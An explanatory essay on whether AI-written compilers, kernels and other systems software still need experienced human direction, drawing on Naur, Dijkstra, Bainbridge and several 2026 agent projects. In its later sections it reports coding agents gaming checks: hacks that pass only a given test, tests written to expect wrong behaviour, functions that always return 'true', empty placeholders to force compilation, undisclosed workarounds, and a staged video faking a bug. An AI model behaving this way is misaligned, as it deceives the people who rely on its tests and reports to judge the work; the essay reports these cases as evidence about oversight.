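# Whether AI Code Generation Still Needs Experienced Human Judgement on Hard Systems Software

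## The question and the terms it needs

Systems software is the software that other software runs on, such as compilers, operating-system kernels, device drivers and databases. Until recently, specialists wrote nearly all of it by hand. In 2026, AI systems began producing compilers and kernels in weeks or days, and in one case in under an hour. Engineers now disagree about whether an experienced person must direct the work for the results to be reliable.

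Much of the caution comes from the people who ran the projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) reported that 16 AI agents had written a C compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added that it was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". Suiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (June 2026) described a small Windows-style kernel that an agent took from an empty directory to a successful boot. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche then called it "not ready to trust". Ho's *I Came, I Prompted, I Left Part 2* described a graphics driver that two people built in about a month instead of the usual years. Ho reported that the driver complied with its graphics standard but was "not yet ready for end users".

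Some agent-written systems code has shipped, though. In August 2026 the makers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, released a version that agents had translated from one programming language into another, with about a million new lines of code. The database developer Paul Dix (2026), in *The end of programming*, took this as a sign that most software will soon consist of code no person has read. He also noted that one developer, Jarred Sumner, drove the whole rewrite and built the framework in which the agents worked. The answer to this report's question therefore depends on the system, on what the person contributed, on what "reliable" has to mean, and on the date. The date matters because models change quickly. The Claude model just before the one Carlini used could not produce a compiler that built any large project.

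### What compilers and kernels do, and why they are hard

A compiler translates the source code that a programmer writes into instructions that a processor carries out. The translation has to be exact. If a loop in the source code should stop before 10 but the compiled program stops after 10, the compiler is wrong, probably for every program that contains such a loop. The fault is also hard to trace. If it makes a database lose a record, someone who reads the database's source code will find nothing wrong with it.

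A compiler is a series of programs run in order. One part works out the grammar of the source code, another checks that the operations make sense, others rewrite the program to run faster, and the last picks the processor instructions. Each part relies on guarantees from the parts before it, so a harmless-looking change in one can break another. Faults can also appear only when files are combined, and Carlini had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

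The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, processes (running programs) and hardware, and every other program relies on it to work correctly. A kernel bug can let any program on the machine read or destroy another program's data, whereas the harm from a bug in a text editor is usually limited to a lost document.

Kernels are notoriously difficult because of concurrency, meaning that several things happen at once and in no fixed order. Suppose two processors each need a free page of memory at the same moment. Both find page 812 at the top of the list of free pages, and both take it. Two programs now write over each other's data. Kernel programmers prevent this with a lock, which makes one processor wait while the other updates the list. If they forget the lock in one place, the kernel will still boot and pass nearly any ordinary test, because the error occurs only when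 two processors collide within a tiny fraction of a second. When they do collide, the crash comes later, in whichever program next reads the damaged page. Suiche's first post, published in the voice of his AI assistant, describes the correctness criteria for a kernel as "hard to state and harder to check".

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is a language model that writes files, runs commands and tests, and reads the results in a loop. Ordinary software around the model carries out these actions. It sends the model the request and a list of available tools. If the model produces a command to run the tests, for example, the software runs it, adds the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context,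 taking action and verifying results.

In Suiche's kernel run, for instance, one test out of 12 failed. The agent traced the failure to a variable all the test threads shared and gave each thread its own copy. When it ran the tests again, all 12 passed.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" for the software that provides this loop. People also use the word more broadly, for the program, tests and working environment that someone builds around a model so that it can work as an agent. The broader meaning is the useful one for this subject.

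The loop can correct only the errors that its checks detect. Carlini wrote that the program judging the agents' work had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Tests that the agent writes itself are weaker evidence, because a model that has misunderstood the task can repeat the misunderstanding in both the code and the tests. Suiche concedes that this applies to his kernel, which passed tests written by the model.

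A good check needs something outside the code to check against, usually a specification or an oracle. A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough to judge an implementation by. An oracle gives the right answer for comparison, and can be an existing compiler or the original program. Carlini used GCC, the long-established free C compiler, as an oracle. Essence of Software's *LLM coding* points out that engineers can define correctness for a compiler because its input contains no ambiguity, whereas a language model takes a vague request and fills in the missing details, with no guarantee that they match what the person expected. An agent writing a compiler therefore has an unusually clear target, while one asked to "write a modern kernel" has to settle hundreds of questions that the request leaves open.

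### Four degrees of human involvement

In one-shot generation, a person makes one request for a whole system and corrects nothing before judging the result. Suiche's kernel core came close to this, since the written goal was two short sentences.

An unattended run is a long agent run without human intervention, though people may have prepared tests and tools for it. Carlini's compiler is usually called one, but this is a little generous because he watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests as he found them. His project was a series of unattended stretches with human work in between. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commentator who made the same point.

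Guided work is work in which a person reviews, corrects and redirects the agent while it builds. In its everyday form, which Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls turn-based, the agent edits the code, runs the tests and hands back something that should work, and the person directs the next turn. Guided work can also be done on a much larger scale. In *Ginux* (October 2026), Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, reported that an agent took eleven days to build a kernel that runs Linux programs. Kurtzer set the architecture, constraints, milestones, acceptance criteria and stopping points, while the agent wrote, ran, diagnosed and revised the code. Prakash (2026), in *Rocky Linux Creator Built a New "Not Linux" Kernel in 11 Days*, described this as "a person with decades of systems experience steering an agent".

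In the oldest arrangement, hand-writing with AI help, the person writes the program and the model completes a line or fills in a function.

These labels describe what a person does while the agent builds, but they leave out what the person did before, which can be substantial. Suppose Ana has to replace an old program that unpacks her company's archive files. She collects 400 archives, runs the old program on each, and saves the output. She writes a script that compares a new unpacker's output with the saved output and prints the position of the first differing byte. Twelve of the archives are damaged, and on those the old program unpacks half the contents and stops without a warning. Ana asks the people who use the archives, decides that the new program must refuse damaged files with an error message, and changes the expected results for those twelve. Then she adds a rule that rejects any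 change that makes a passing archive fail. All this takes four days. On Friday evening she starts an agent and goes home, and by Saturday morning the new program passes on all 400.

Describing the unpacker as "written overnight without human intervention" would be accurate, but it would leave out the four days in which Ana decided what counts as correct, including the cases where her oracle was wrong. A colleague who typed "write a program that unpacks these archives" and left at the same hour would have intervened no more than she did, and might well have come back to a program that silently loses half a file.

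Real projects look much like Ana's. Carlini wrote that most of his effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback around the model. OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, an account of a product written entirely by agents, similarly describes the engineers' main job as designing environments, specifying intent and building feedback loops.

### Three claims inside "experienced judgement"

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler toolkit and the Swift language, reviewed Carlini's compiler. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarised Lattner as saying that good software depends on judgement, communication and clear abstraction, and that AI has amplified this. Few engineers would disagree, but the statement is so broad that it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against it. The claim that hard systems software still needs an experienced human contains at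 least three narrower claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

The training-data claim is that the person must understand what went into the model's training. The usual argument is that a model does well where it has seen a lot of similar code, and that some apparent successes are memorisation, where the model reproduces code from its training instead of working out a solution. One critic in InfoQ's article objected that the agents had trained "on the same code they were asked to reproduce". If the internet holds a dozen unpackers for Ana's archive format, her agent's success is weak evidence that it could handle a format her company invented. But this argument doesn't show that the person needs to understand the training. Even if performance depends heavily on the training data, an engineer who knows nothing about that data might find the weak spots by trial. Testing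 the claim properly requires comparing the same model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and comparing people with and without knowledge of its training.

The requirements claim is that the person must understand what the system has to do. Ana's decision about damaged archives is an example. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that models can take over well-defined tasks such as sorting algorithms, but that system engineers and architects will still supply the context, "at least in the short term". A test of the requirements claim would keep the model fixed and vary the specification or who writes it. Understanding may not be enough, however. The developer Lalit Maganti, whom Willison (2026) quoted in April, found that AI struggled even with problems he understood deeply if they had no checkable answer. He observed that one can check whether code compiles and passes its tests, but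 a design has no right answer of that kind.

The output claim is that the person must understand what the finished code does. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, holds that engineers cannot delegate this understanding to AI, and allows three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: proofs of concept, personal software and cyberattacks. Dix expects people to review the end result rather than the code. They differ more on whether people must read the code than on whether they must know what it does, since a person can learn a good deal about a program without reading its code, usually by testing it. A stronger method is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that code has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory. Somebody still has to state the property, and here the output claim overlaps with the requirements claim.

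### Three senses of "reliable"

A program can work once, meaning that it boots, compiles the example, or passes the tests that the agent could see throughout its work. This is some evidence that the program is correct, because most incorrect kernels do not boot at all, but it is also the easiest kind of success to show on video.

Working on unseen inputs is a harder standard. Researchers measure it with hidden tests, which the agent never sees and which are used only to grade its result. A task is fully resolved when the program passes every test for it, so an agent that passes 198 of 200 tests on every task passes 99% of the tests but fully resolves none of the tasks. For systems software, the share of tasks fully resolved is often the more informative measure. Suppose a compiler handles 999 of 1,000 source files correctly and its failures are independent. The chance that it correctly builds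 a program of 1,000 files is then 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Real failures cluster, so the 37% is only illustrative, but a compiler can have an excellent average and still fail on many large programs.

Unseen inputs also include those an attacker chooses. Linux has been in daily use for decades, and thousands of programmers have examined its code. Even so, Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, that OpenAI's agents had built working attacks on 948 separate flaws in its kernel. Long human experience evidently does not guarantee reliability in this sense, and a fair comparison has to hold human-written and agent-written code to the same standard.

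Reliable software also has to keep working as people or agents change it. A regression is a change that breaks something that worked before, and towards the end of Carlini's project, new features and fixes frequently caused them. This kind of reliability is partly separate from correctness on the day of release, because code can give the right answer on every input and still be too tangled for a person or an agent to add to safely. If Ana's company starts to encrypt its archives next spring, her 400 test files will catch damage to the old features only where one of the files happens to touch the broken part. Most of the life of systems software consists of such changes. In the debate over Carlini's compiler, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky remarked that GCC fully worked for the C language of 1987. It spent the following decades adapting to new versions of the language, new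 processors and new libraries. Kurtzer listed long-term maintenance among the things AI does not yet supply. The compilers and kernels that agents wrote in 2026 are only months old, so there is far less evidence about how well they can be maintained than about whether they run.

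## The view that engineers must understand the work they direct

The best-known argument that programmers must understand their programs comes from *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), and it is more about maintaining software than writing it. Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, held that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the program text is secondary. The first case he gives as evidence is a compiler.

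One team, group A, had written a compiler that worked very well. Another team, group B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group A gave group B the full annotated source code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, and made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Group A noticed immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any help from group A, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure "entirely ineffective".

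Group B was motivated and had all the documents, but Naur concluded that it lacked a "theory" of the compiler. He took this sense of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the outside world each piece of code deals with, why the code takes the form it does, and where a new feature belongs. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some fit the design and others are patches, and Naur thought only a person with the theory could tell them apart. He thought no document could convey this ability, because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and people can't reduce such resemblances to rules any more than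 they can write rules for recognising a face.

Naur also said that a program dies when its team breaks up, even if computers still run it, and that the death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change. He called revival from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to discard the old code and start again. By this definition, a kernel that an agent wrote and no person has studied was never alive, even if it runs well. But his evidence is slight. Besides the compiler, he describes only one other system, a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories, whose fault-finders relied almost entirely on the annotated program text and their years of experience with it. He did not look for teams that had managed well with documents alone.

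### Imprecise instructions and unpractised supervisors

Edsger Dijkstra's argument concerns an earlier stage, when a person tells the machine what to do. In the late 1970s, his *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* attacked proposals for computers that would take instructions in ordinary language. Their proponents hoped that people would have less to do if the machine did more. Dijkstra replied that formal notation helps people because it rules out nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He described the naturalness of our native tongues as the ease with which we can make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

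An engineer might ask for a kernel that gives every program the memory it requests and never stops a program because memory has run out. No machine with finite memory can do both. A programmer who writes the allocation function by hand will discover the conflict, because the function has to return something when no free page is left. An agent given the same request also has to return something, and it may well choose which requirement to break without telling the engineer.

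Dijkstra suspected that natural-language machines would be as hard to build as to use. They now exist, but coding agents still write in formal programming languages, and compilers still reject much of the nonsense in their code. Nothing comparable checks what the person asked for, so I think Dijkstra's argument is now best read as one about requirements.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the people who supervise automatic machinery in process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over demands more skill than normal running, but the operator has stopped practising. Operators develop their knowledge of a plant only by applying it and seeing whether it works. Bainbridge worried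 that the supervisors of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The same worry applies to the guided projects of 2026. Kurtzer had decades of systems experience before he directed an agent, so his kernel is weak evidence of what someone who has only directed agents could do. There is also some evidence that people learn less when they use agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved people's initial accuracy on a task but harmed their understanding of the code.

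Bainbridge's other point, about monitoring, applies less well to code review. She cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. A code reviewer can take breaks, and Bainbridge herself noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The pressure returns when agents produce code faster than anyone can read it, and Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, mentions projects that add millions of lines a month. One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, softwaredoug (2026), in *write code*, says that engineers still benefit from writing some code themselves, even with models as capable as Anthropic's Fable.

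### Clarity, ownership and risk

Ewerlöf makes the current case in terms close to Naur's, treating code as a side product of reaching clarity. On this view, engineers discover what the system should do while working out the code, and they skip that step if they receive the code ready-made. He also argues that a person has to answer for the software, because nobody can fine or imprison an AI, and that people cannot take responsibility for what they do not understand.

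The accountability argument is weaker than the one about clarity. A hospital director is accountable for scanners without knowing how they work, and relies on tests, suppliers and maintenance contracts. Someone must also be accountable for a compiler, but that doesn't show that the compiler will fail if that person doesn't understand it.

Ewerlöf exempts personal software, proofs of concept, cyberattacks and throwaway automation from the requirement that engineers understand the code. In a cyberattack the risk falls on somebody else, and in the other cases it is tolerable. For throwaway automation, the budget only covers checking the results. Elsewhere, he says, the time spent on understanding code should depend on how many people a failure would reach, how far it would spread, what would contain it and how soon someone would notice. A kernel in general use is high-risk by all of these measures,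 since every program depends on it and a missing lock can go unnoticed for months. A demonstration kernel in a virtual machine is a proof of concept, so the fact that Suiche's kernel boots is consistent with Ewerlöf's view.

Some engineers have turned the view into a working rule. Lewin (2026), in *Advarer mot forståelses-gjeld*, a Norwegian developer's warning about "understanding debt", suggests asking before each change whether one could explain it to a technical lead. LLVM, the compiler project that Lattner founded, requires contributors to review all AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to, and says they should be able to answer questions about it. Rudra (2026) reported the rule in January in *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* mainly cites a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025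 and the time it takes to review them, so the policy is better evidence of how much code volunteers have time to check than of what agents can write.

### The argument from the best-specified case

In a Hacker News thread, a commenter called chermi blamed the failures of coding agents on incomplete specifications and poor testing. Another commenter, pron, answered with the example of Carlini's compiler. The agents had a full specification, thousands of tests written by people, and a reference implementation that was also in the model's training data. "It's hard to imagine a better tested, better-specified project," pron wrote. By pron's account, the agents still produced 100,000 lines for a job that needed about 20,000, and nobody could salvage the code because any fix broke something else. If agents cannot produce maintainable code under those conditions, they must be even less able to do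 so for ordinary software, which has vaguer specifications and thinner tests.

pron also proposes a mechanism. Programmers rely on invariants, conditions that the code keeps true at all times, such as "this list is always sorted". pron once asked an agent to maintain a data structure so that the program could avoid a slow loop. The agent did so, but it also put the slow loop into the code that used the structure, in case it had maintained the structure incorrectly. The program gives the right answer either way, so a test of its behaviour will pass. But a later reader, human or machine, can't tell whether the invariant holds, and the fallback hides any bug that breaks it. Naur's group B had also proposed changes that could work and still damage the design.

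Better training may not fix sloppy code soon. Sebastian points out that hidden tests give a clear signal for rewarding correct code, but judging whether code is sloppy often takes human intuition, and using an AI as the judge rarely works. The speed of generating code adds to the problem. Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, compares agent-built software to a house whose owner kept adding rooms for 40 years. When a feature took a week to build, people had a reason to leave it out.

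The compiler is weaker evidence about other software than it seems. "Unsalvageable" is pron's word. Carlini said that he had tried hard to fix several limitations and had not fully succeeded, but his account for Anthropic also says that he responded to regressions by adding an automatic pipeline and stricter checks to stop new changes from breaking old code. The argument also assumes that a clear specification makes a program easy. Compilers are unusually well specified, but their parts depend closely on one another, and a business application with a vague specification and loosely connected parts might survive bad code better. The evidence also comes from one project with one model from February 2026, while pron's claim was about "today's agents".

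### Three premises and the replies to them

Stated as an argument, the view has a premise for each kind of understanding:

1. A model writes good code where its training covered similar code and poor code elsewhere, so the person directing it must understand what it was trained on.
2. A request never settles everything that a hard system has to do, so the person must understand the requirements well enough to settle the rest.
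3. Tests miss some of the properties that keep software reliable, so the person must understand what the finished code does and why.

The conclusion that hard systems software needs an experienced engineer also depends on the assumption that an agent cannot supply this understanding itself. People who hold this view seldom argue for that assumption separately, and several of the replies are objections to it.

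The training-data premise has the least support. One developer in pron's thread was converting a program from Ruby to Python. The agents handled the database code surprisingly well but failed on Ruby's "blocks", pieces of code that a program passes to a function, which have no close equivalent in Python. The developer found this weak spot by trying the conversion, and only afterwards guessed that the training data held few such conversions. pron's own example also fits the premise poorly, because the model had trained on existing compilers, and a person reasoning from the training data would have expected the project to go well. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) challenges the premise more directly with the finding stated in its title; metaprogramming means writing programs that produce other programs. The premise would be false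 if engineers who knew what was in the training data predicted a model's failures no better than engineers who had only used the model for a few weeks.

A comment on Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) illustrates the requirements premise. An engineer recalls working in 1977 on an all-digital telephone switch. The team planned a neat set of layers, but the plan failed because telephone signalling had accumulated a century of special cases. The team had to borrow a veteran telephony engineer called George. The programmers could not work out from programming skill what some piece of equipment would do next, so they went to his office all day to ask, and sometimes he had to consult his binders.

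A commenter in pron's thread suggests getting round this by having an agent derive a specification from the old program, then write the new one from that. This can work where an old program exists, though the specification will inherit the old program's mistakes, as Ana's would have with the twelve damaged archives. Another commenter objects that a sufficiently complete specification is indistinguishable from source code, which would make writing one as hard as programming. This objection is too strong, because "Return the same items in ascending order" completely specifies what a sorting program must return without saying how to do it quickly. Refuting the requirements premise would require agents directed by people with no knowledge of a field to keep producing systems that experienced users of such systems accept, because the agents had asked the right questions or found the answers themselves.

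The usual reply to the output premise is that nobody understood large systems before AI either. Surfing Complexity quotes the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, who wondered whether anyone knows how their telephone works, given the routing algorithms, satellites and repair crews involved. Nakazawa says that most people at big technology companies don't understand much of the code. Simon Wardley answers, in the comments on the telephone post, that an executive who never reads code relies on a chain of people who do, and that somewhere in that chain the understanding exists or can at least be recovered. He argues that with generated code, developers have delegated the understanding too. This seems right as far as it goes, because the output premise requires only that someone understand each part, not that anyone understand the whole. Nakazawa doesn't really disagree, since he also says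 that strong ownership and domain expertise make engineers effective with agents.

A more radical reply is that no person needs to hold the understanding. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) quotes Naur and answers, "We claim the opposite." It argues that agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory of a program has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) relies more on prose, and favours programs written as explanatory text with the code embedded in it. Neither proposal explains why group B missed the design despite having both code and prose. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) offers a partial substitute for the understanding. It argues that if developers no longer learn how a system behaves by building it, they will depend more on the records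 it produces while running, so agents should write code that produces good records.

Some evidence also suggests that agents form a picture of the program as they work. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applied simple statistical probes to the internal states of language models during editing, and recovered properties of both the current program and versions the agent had not yet written. This counts against Naur's claim that the theory of a program is "inextricably bound to human beings", although such a picture falls short of a theory in his sense, which includes being able to justify the design and relate it to the outside world.

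Naur's compiler example suggests a fairly easy test of whether an agent can have such a theory. Researchers could give an agent an unfamiliar compiler, its documentation and a new feature to add, then ask the compiler's original designers whether the result uses the existing structure or patches around it. Refuting the output premise would take longer, because agents would have to spend years maintaining a large system that no person had studied, as the demands on it changed. Regressions would have to be no more common, and the effort per change would have to grow no faster, than in comparable systems whose engineers know the code.

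## The views that judgement moves to design and testing, or can be dispensed with

Two other views start from the fact that agents now write much of the code. On the design-and-testing view, people still make the decisions that matter, but those decisions are about architecture, boundaries and tests. On the no-reading view, nobody needs to read the code if the checks are good enough. People often confuse the two because one team can hold both, but which decisions need a person is a separate question from what checks can detect. Someone could believe that tests catch nearly everything and still think that only an experienced engineer can write those tests.

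### A million lines from an empty repository

OpenAI's harness engineering report, which Ryan Lopopolo published in February 2026, is the most detailed account of the design-and-testing view in practice. His team started with an empty repository (the store for a project's files and their history) in late August 2025 and made it a rule that no person would write any code. The agent, Codex, wrote even the initial scaffolding, guided by a few existing templates. Five months later the repository held about a million lines. The team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

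In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview from April, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half of the project he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what tool, document or constraint it lacked, and had Codex write that too. For example, if a missing time limit on a network call sets off an alarm, Lopopolo tells Codex to add the limit and to record in the project's reliability document that every network call needs one. The engineer makes the judgement once, and the agents apply it to all later code.

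Naur thought that no document could hold what programmers know about a program. A rule about time limits is easy to write down, but explaining which of several working changes fits the design is harder. The team partly addressed this by giving the agents fewer choices. Within each business area, code can depend on other code in only one direction, through a fixed series of layers from data types to user interface. Automatic checks reject anything else, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it. Lopopolo remarked that teams usually postpone an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers.

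The team ran into several problems. It first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, which took up context the agents needed for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a directory of documents, and gave a recurring agent the job of finding stale ones. The people testing the product then couldn't keep up, so the team let agents start their own copies of the application, operate them and read their logs. The agents also copied bad patterns already in the code. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, until they wrote their preferences down as rules and had background agents look for violations. Agents reviewed each other's changes, but at first the agent that had written a change accepted every objection, and some changes were never finalised. The team told the reviewing agents to favour merging and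 let the writing agents dispute objections.

People still set priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. By April they reviewed code mostly after it had been merged, as a sample to see where the agents performed poorly. A person still had to approve a basic test of the application before each release.

Birgitta Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, objected that these measures all protect the internal quality of the code, and that she saw no verification of what the software does. She added that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The first objection is a little too strong, because Codex does reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it and record the result. But a video is weak evidence if the agent can stage it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic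 coding*, Dan Luu recalls asking Codex in mid-2025 which change had introduced a bug. It produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu then tried the feature by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

OpenAI's report gives no bug rates, and Lopopolo agreed that the product, a desktop application, is not infrastructure with strict reliability targets. He also said that nobody should assume the method works in a codebase that did not start empty, and that the team does not know how well the architecture will remain coherent over years.

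### Replacing the engine of a nine-year-old project

SkyWalking, an open-source system for monitoring other software, is much closer to the cases that worry the sceptics. It is nine years old and runs in hundreds of production deployments. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (March 2026) describes how a maintainer used agents to replace the compilers for the small languages users write monitoring rules in. The agents changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks. The maintainer estimated that a senior engineer would have needed five to eight months.

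Before any agent wrote code, the maintainer decided what to replace, how to replace it, and what had to stay the same. The compilers' internals could change completely, but the rule syntax, configuration keys and metric names had to stay byte-for-byte identical because users had built dashboards and alarms on them. An agent reading the repository can't see the dashboards at other companies that will go blank if a metric's name changes.

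The maintainer then designed a test that ran more than 1,290 rule expressions through both the old and the new engine and required the results to match. The old engine's output was the standard for correctness, as the output of Ana's old unpacker had been. A second set of tests started the whole server with real storage.

These tests gave the maintainer a lot of confidence, but they did not make it safe to stop reading the code. The coding agent, Claude, sometimes passed a specification test with a hack that handled only that test. It also wrote tests that expected its own wrong behaviour, and a different company's agent caught some of these. When an obstacle conflicted with the plan, Claude improvised a workaround without saying so. The maintainer regularly had to cancel the run, revise the plan and start again, and reviewed how the code worked as well as what it produced.

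The SkyWalking account supports the claim that a person had to draw the boundaries, but it gives less support to the idea that the person can then step back. The maintainer also wrote that no AI could have planned the changes without deep knowledge of the project, but nobody tested this by asking an agent to try. The agent could, for instance, have listed every external interface from the documentation and let the maintainer mark the omissions.

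Other engineers who have given up writing code by hand still read it. Russo (2026), in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, describes his work as mostly planning and validation, with a little implementation by agents in between. He reads each change as he would a colleague's, and finds agents bad at noticing when old code needs restructuring. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls review the most valuable skill in software now, though he thinks a lone developer without users needs a different approach from a team with a ten-year-old application. ezyang (2026) suggests that people who want to understand every line should direct the agent so closely that it acts as a fast typist, since nobody complains about reading code they have just written. This would also address some of Bainbridge's worry about lost practice, but it would give up much of the speed.

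### Code that nobody reads

Willison (2026) wrote in August that looking over every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". Luu makes the fullest argument for going further and shipping code without human review. Luu argues that an agent can generate more code than ten people can read, and that review doesn't catch enough bugs anyway, since the companies that rely on it ship a great many. Luu would put the effort into generating tests instead, because time spent that way finds more bugs.

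Luu's evidence comes from Centaur, a small processor company where he spent the first decade of his career. When he left in 2013, about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines ran new random tests, and the rest reran tests that had previously found a bug. People did not review each other's designs unless someone asked, and they wrote almost no tests by hand. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu guesses that typical software companies ship bugs at perhaps a thousand times that rate per person. He answers the objection that processors are a special case by saying that he has since tried the method on every kind of software that people told him it couldn't handle, and that it worked each time.

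The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Luu himself thinks the largest difference between Centaur and other companies was probably its test engineers, who made a career of testing and got very good at it. Second, when Centaur skipped review, no second person studied the design, but its designer presumably understood it, whereas there may be nobody who understands an agent-written system.

Luu also describes what agents do badly. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Luu reported that, as of June 2026, a model could write a fuzzer for most projects that would find real bugs within minutes but miss basic cases that a hasty human tester would have covered. A fuzzer for Ana's unpacker, for example, might pack random files, unpack them and compare the results with the originals. If it varies only the files' contents, it will never find a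 bug that requires an empty file, a 300-character name and an archive split into two parts. Luu found that models do not vary or combine such conditions well unless the user directs them. He had not managed to build a process that improved quality without outside feedback, either from a person or from the logs, traces and support tickets of a limited release.

For some properties, measurement is clearly better than reading the code. No reviewer can tell from the code that a service will start in under 800 milliseconds. OpenAI's agents start the service and look at its traces, which are timed records of what a program did while running.

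Agents can also cheat on tests, and StrongDM, a security software company, built its process around this problem. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. The team's agents soon learned to pass narrow tests by having a function always return "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It also had agents build working imitations of Slack, Jira and other services the product connects to, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The team uses a language model to estimate what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user.

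In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison, who had visited the team, admired the hidden scenarios and compared them to an outside testing team. He was less happy about the suggested spending of $1,000 per engineer per day. Scoring by satisfaction is also a problem because the product manages who may access what. A permissions system that satisfies users in 99.9% of runs could still let the wrong person in during the other 0.1%. McCarthy gives no figures for bugs or security failures. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the no-review rule inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. That is a good reason to be cautious about deploying the software, but it doesn't affect whether the checks work.

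The best shipped example is Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, seeing only the change and none of the writer's reasoning. In one case, the new code compiled but freed memory that another library was still using, and a reviewing agent noticed that the library would later free it again. The final version had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which contains over a million assertions and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. In July, Willison found the Rust version inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on millions of machines.

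Nobody could have read a million new lines in that time, so Bun is good evidence that unread systems code can ship. But Sumner, who wrote the first version of Bun, chose a close translation over a redesign. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to map Zig patterns to Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before running it on 1,448. He then watched the runs for most of the 11 days. At one point the agents made the code compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, and he had to change their instructions. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running.

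Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, explains that automatic checks work best when they leave a coding agent little room to cheat. Regehr, a computer scientist who builds tools for software developers, asked Codex to write functions that a compiler uses to work out facts about a number in advance, such as that its last bit must be zero. Such a function has to be sound, so that everything it reports is true, and should be precise, so that it reports as much as possible. On its own, Codex did moderately well. With one tool that checked soundness and another that measured precision, it produced better functions than Regehr had seen in LLVM or in his own group's research. An agent could easily cheat either tool alone, since a function that reports nothing is perfectly sound, but it is very hard to cheat both.

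Regehr knows of no such tools for architecture, maintainability, needless complexity or much of security. An agent once gave him an elaborate mechanism for coordinating simultaneous tasks in a program that only does one thing at a time, and no test would have caught it. In March 2026 he concluded that generated code was generally unsuitable where those qualities matter. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quoted in September, is more optimistic. He relies on daily fuzzing and on automated reviews and restructuring, and says that without such measures the code can become a mess.

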